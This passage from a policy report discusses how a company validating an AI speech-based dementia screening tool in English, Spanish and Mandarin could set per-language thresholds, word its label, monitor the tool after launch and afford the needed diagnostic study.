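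#### Thresholds

The company should set one threshold per language on separate data before the study starts. Whether people tested in a second language need a different threshold depends on how patients with the condition score, which the Sheffield study could not measure. Suppose, as before, that healthy monolingual speakers average 40 on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 18, that healthy second-language speakers average 52, and that the tool flags everyone above 60. Suppose also that monolingual patients average 80, so the tool detects 87% of them.

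If speaking a second language adds 12 points for patients too, they average 92. Raising the threshold for second-language speakers to 72 would then restore the false positive rate to 13% and sensitivity to 87%. If it adds nothing for patients, they average 80, and the same change would cut sensitivity to 67%. In that case, a threshold of 66 would give 78% sensitivity and 78% specificity. Both are above the minimums, but too close to them for the study to prove it.

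A separate threshold for each version of the test is easy to defend legally. A threshold that depends on the patient's first language is riskier in the United States, because it treats people differently based on a trait linked to national origin. Adjusting for years of schooling and years of using the language would be safer, and clinicians already adjust many memory tests for education.

#### Label and monitoring

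If every group passes, the label could read:

> This tool is for adults aged 60 and over with memory complaints who are tested in English, Spanish or Mandarin. The patient must have grown up speaking the test language or used it daily for at least ten years. The tool should not be used with an interpreter, or if a relative reports that the patient usually mixes languages. Patients who do not meet these conditions should have a clinical assessment in their strongest language.

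Under this text, the label should give, for each of the six groups, the number of people and the tool's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals. Half of the study's participants would have the condition by design, so the company should calculate positive predictive value from the condition's prevalence in ordinary memory clinics.

After launch, the software would record the test language, the patient's first language and every rejected recording. The company would compare the rate at which the tool flags patients in each group with the rate expected from the study, and pay for full assessments of a random sample of cleared patients from each group. The tool's speech recogniser probably comes from another company, whose updates could improve English transcripts while making Mandarin ones worse. The FDA has asked for ideas on detecting such changes, and Covington mentions contracts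 and technical controls. The simplest control is to run the same stored recordings in all three languages after each update, before patients use the new version. Voice recordings are difficult to anonymise, but Saunders and colleagues describe a method in which hospitals share only what a model has learned and keep their recordings.

### Whether small companies can afford it

A study of 2,400 people with specialist diagnoses in three languages would be larger than the Sheffield study or the US competition dataset, and many small companies could not pay for it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the FDA that generative AI devices could widen access to care in underserved communities and that badly judged rules could delay them. Companies would most likely respond to a strict requirement by labeling their tools for native English speakers only, which would leave everyone else without a tool.

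A company can spread its costs over time. It could start by testing 50 healthy people in each group. If the tool flagged 16 of the 50 in one group, the false positive rate would be 32%, with a 95% interval of about 21% to 46%. That would be enough to show a serious problem before the company had spent much. Testing the English version alone then takes about 800 people, and the company could add other languages later through separate applications. Innolitics counted 12 Special 510(k)s, a shorter filing for changes to a maker's own device, among the FDA's AI authorisations in one quarter of 2026. One of them extended brain-imaging software to adolescents. However, nothing would oblige the company to add the other languages, and an English-only product might be profitable enough.

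Recruitment can also cost less than expected. Saunders and colleagues found that video calls and community outreach can reach diverse groups better than waiting for volunteers, although the compression in video software may distort the sound measurements. The FDA's discussion paper raises the idea of independent organisations maintaining shared test sets. Several companies could then split the cost of diagnosing the same Mandarin speakers. This works only if their tools use the same tasks, since a recording of someone describing a picture can't be used to test a tool designed for speech about the news.

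The company might instead ask to launch with less evidence and collect the rest from patients after sale. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) says that the FDA has offered this option before for other devices but has been reluctant to accept it in practice. The approach also works poorly for speech tools, because the patients whom the tool wrongly clears are the least likely to return for a full assessment.

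The planned study needs about 2,400 diagnostic assessments. If the company skips it, a tool whose false positive rate was 20 points higher for second-language speakers, as in Sheffield, would cause 2,400 extra unnecessary assessments once 12,000 healthy second-language speakers had taken it. Memory clinics would pay for these assessments, and healthy people would wait months to learn that they don't have dementia. The study would not close the gap by itself, but it would show the company where to set the threshold or which patients to leave off the label.
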